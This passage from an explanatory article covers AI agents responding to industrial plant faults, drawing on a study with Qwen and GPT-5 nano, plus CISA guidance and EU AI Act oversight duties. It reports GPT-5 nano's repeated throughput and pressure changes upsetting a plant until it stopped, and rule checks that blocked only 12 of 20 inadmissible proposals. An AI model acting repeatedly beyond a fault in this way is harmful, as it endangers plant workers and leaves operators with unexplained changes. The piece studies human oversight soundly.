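In four scenarios, the condenser lost cooling. In a separate analysis, Vyas and Mercangöz found that no single permitted action would have kept the plant within its limits in any of them, although a combination might have. The best available decision was to escalate, and the policy used in that analysis did so. The live agents had no option to escalate. After four rejected proposals, the judge and the rules left the plant without a new command.

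That default is dangerous if an operator assumes that the agent is dealing with the problem. In these four scenarios, the plant stopped 9 to 13 minutes after the first fault. With Qwen, rules and simulation, the agent took an average of 6.6 minutes to make its proposals. If detection took a minute and a half before that, the operator would have about one to five minutes left, and might not know that anything was wrong.

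The agent therefore needs a deadline based on the operator's time budget. When the example vessel's outlet blocks, that budget leaves the agent only 3 minutes, so it is better to raise the alarm at once and let the agent work alongside the operator. A slow drift leaves hours, so the agent can reasonably try to handle it first and report afterwards.

Several other events should end an attempt early:

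- No proposal passes the checks.
- An action does not have the predicted effect within a set time. If the agent starts a standby pump and the flow does not return, its diagnosis is probably wrong.
- The agent has already acted a set number of times on the same fault. In one scenario, GPT-5 nano's repeated changes to throughput and pressure upset the rest of the plant, which stopped after the original fault had gone.
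- The readings behind the diagnosis disagree. An agent that relies on A, B and M has no better way than the monitor to tell which is right.
- The plant has moved outside the conditions on which engineers tested the agent.

Fixed rules can enforce most of these, but writing a complete set is hard. The researchers' rules blocked 12 of 20 proposals designed to be inadmissible.

When the agent escalates, it should stop acting, leave the loops in a known state, and list what it tried and what happened. Otherwise the operator inherits both the original fault and a series of unexplained changes. Even a good agent worsens Bainbridge's problem, because if it handles the pump failures, operators lose their practice on easy cases and get called only for leaks and lost cooling. A plant that installs such an agent should therefore increase simulator training, and could leave some of the easy faults to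 people.

### What official guidance requires

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cybersecurity centre and partner agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, including plant controls. The voluntary guidance recommends keeping people responsible for safety, involving them in important decisions, and making sure operators can carry on when the AI fails. It advises against letting language models make safety decisions, and it warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need during an outage, which is Bainbridge's second premise.

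The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it covers fewer plants. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. High-risk systems include safety components used to supply water, gas, heating or electricity, and the Act's preamble gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. A refinery's anomaly monitor is not automatically on that list, although AI built into regulated products such as pressure equipment can also count as high-risk.

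These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Neither text specifies how long an operator should have to take over, or how often operators should practise doing so. But the duty to provide a safe stop requires more than switching off the agent. If an agent has half closed the vessel's outlet when someone presses the stop button, the level keeps rising by 1 point a minute. The plant has to decide beforehand whether the valve returns to its earlier position, is handed back to the ordinary controller, or stays where it is while the inlet closes.
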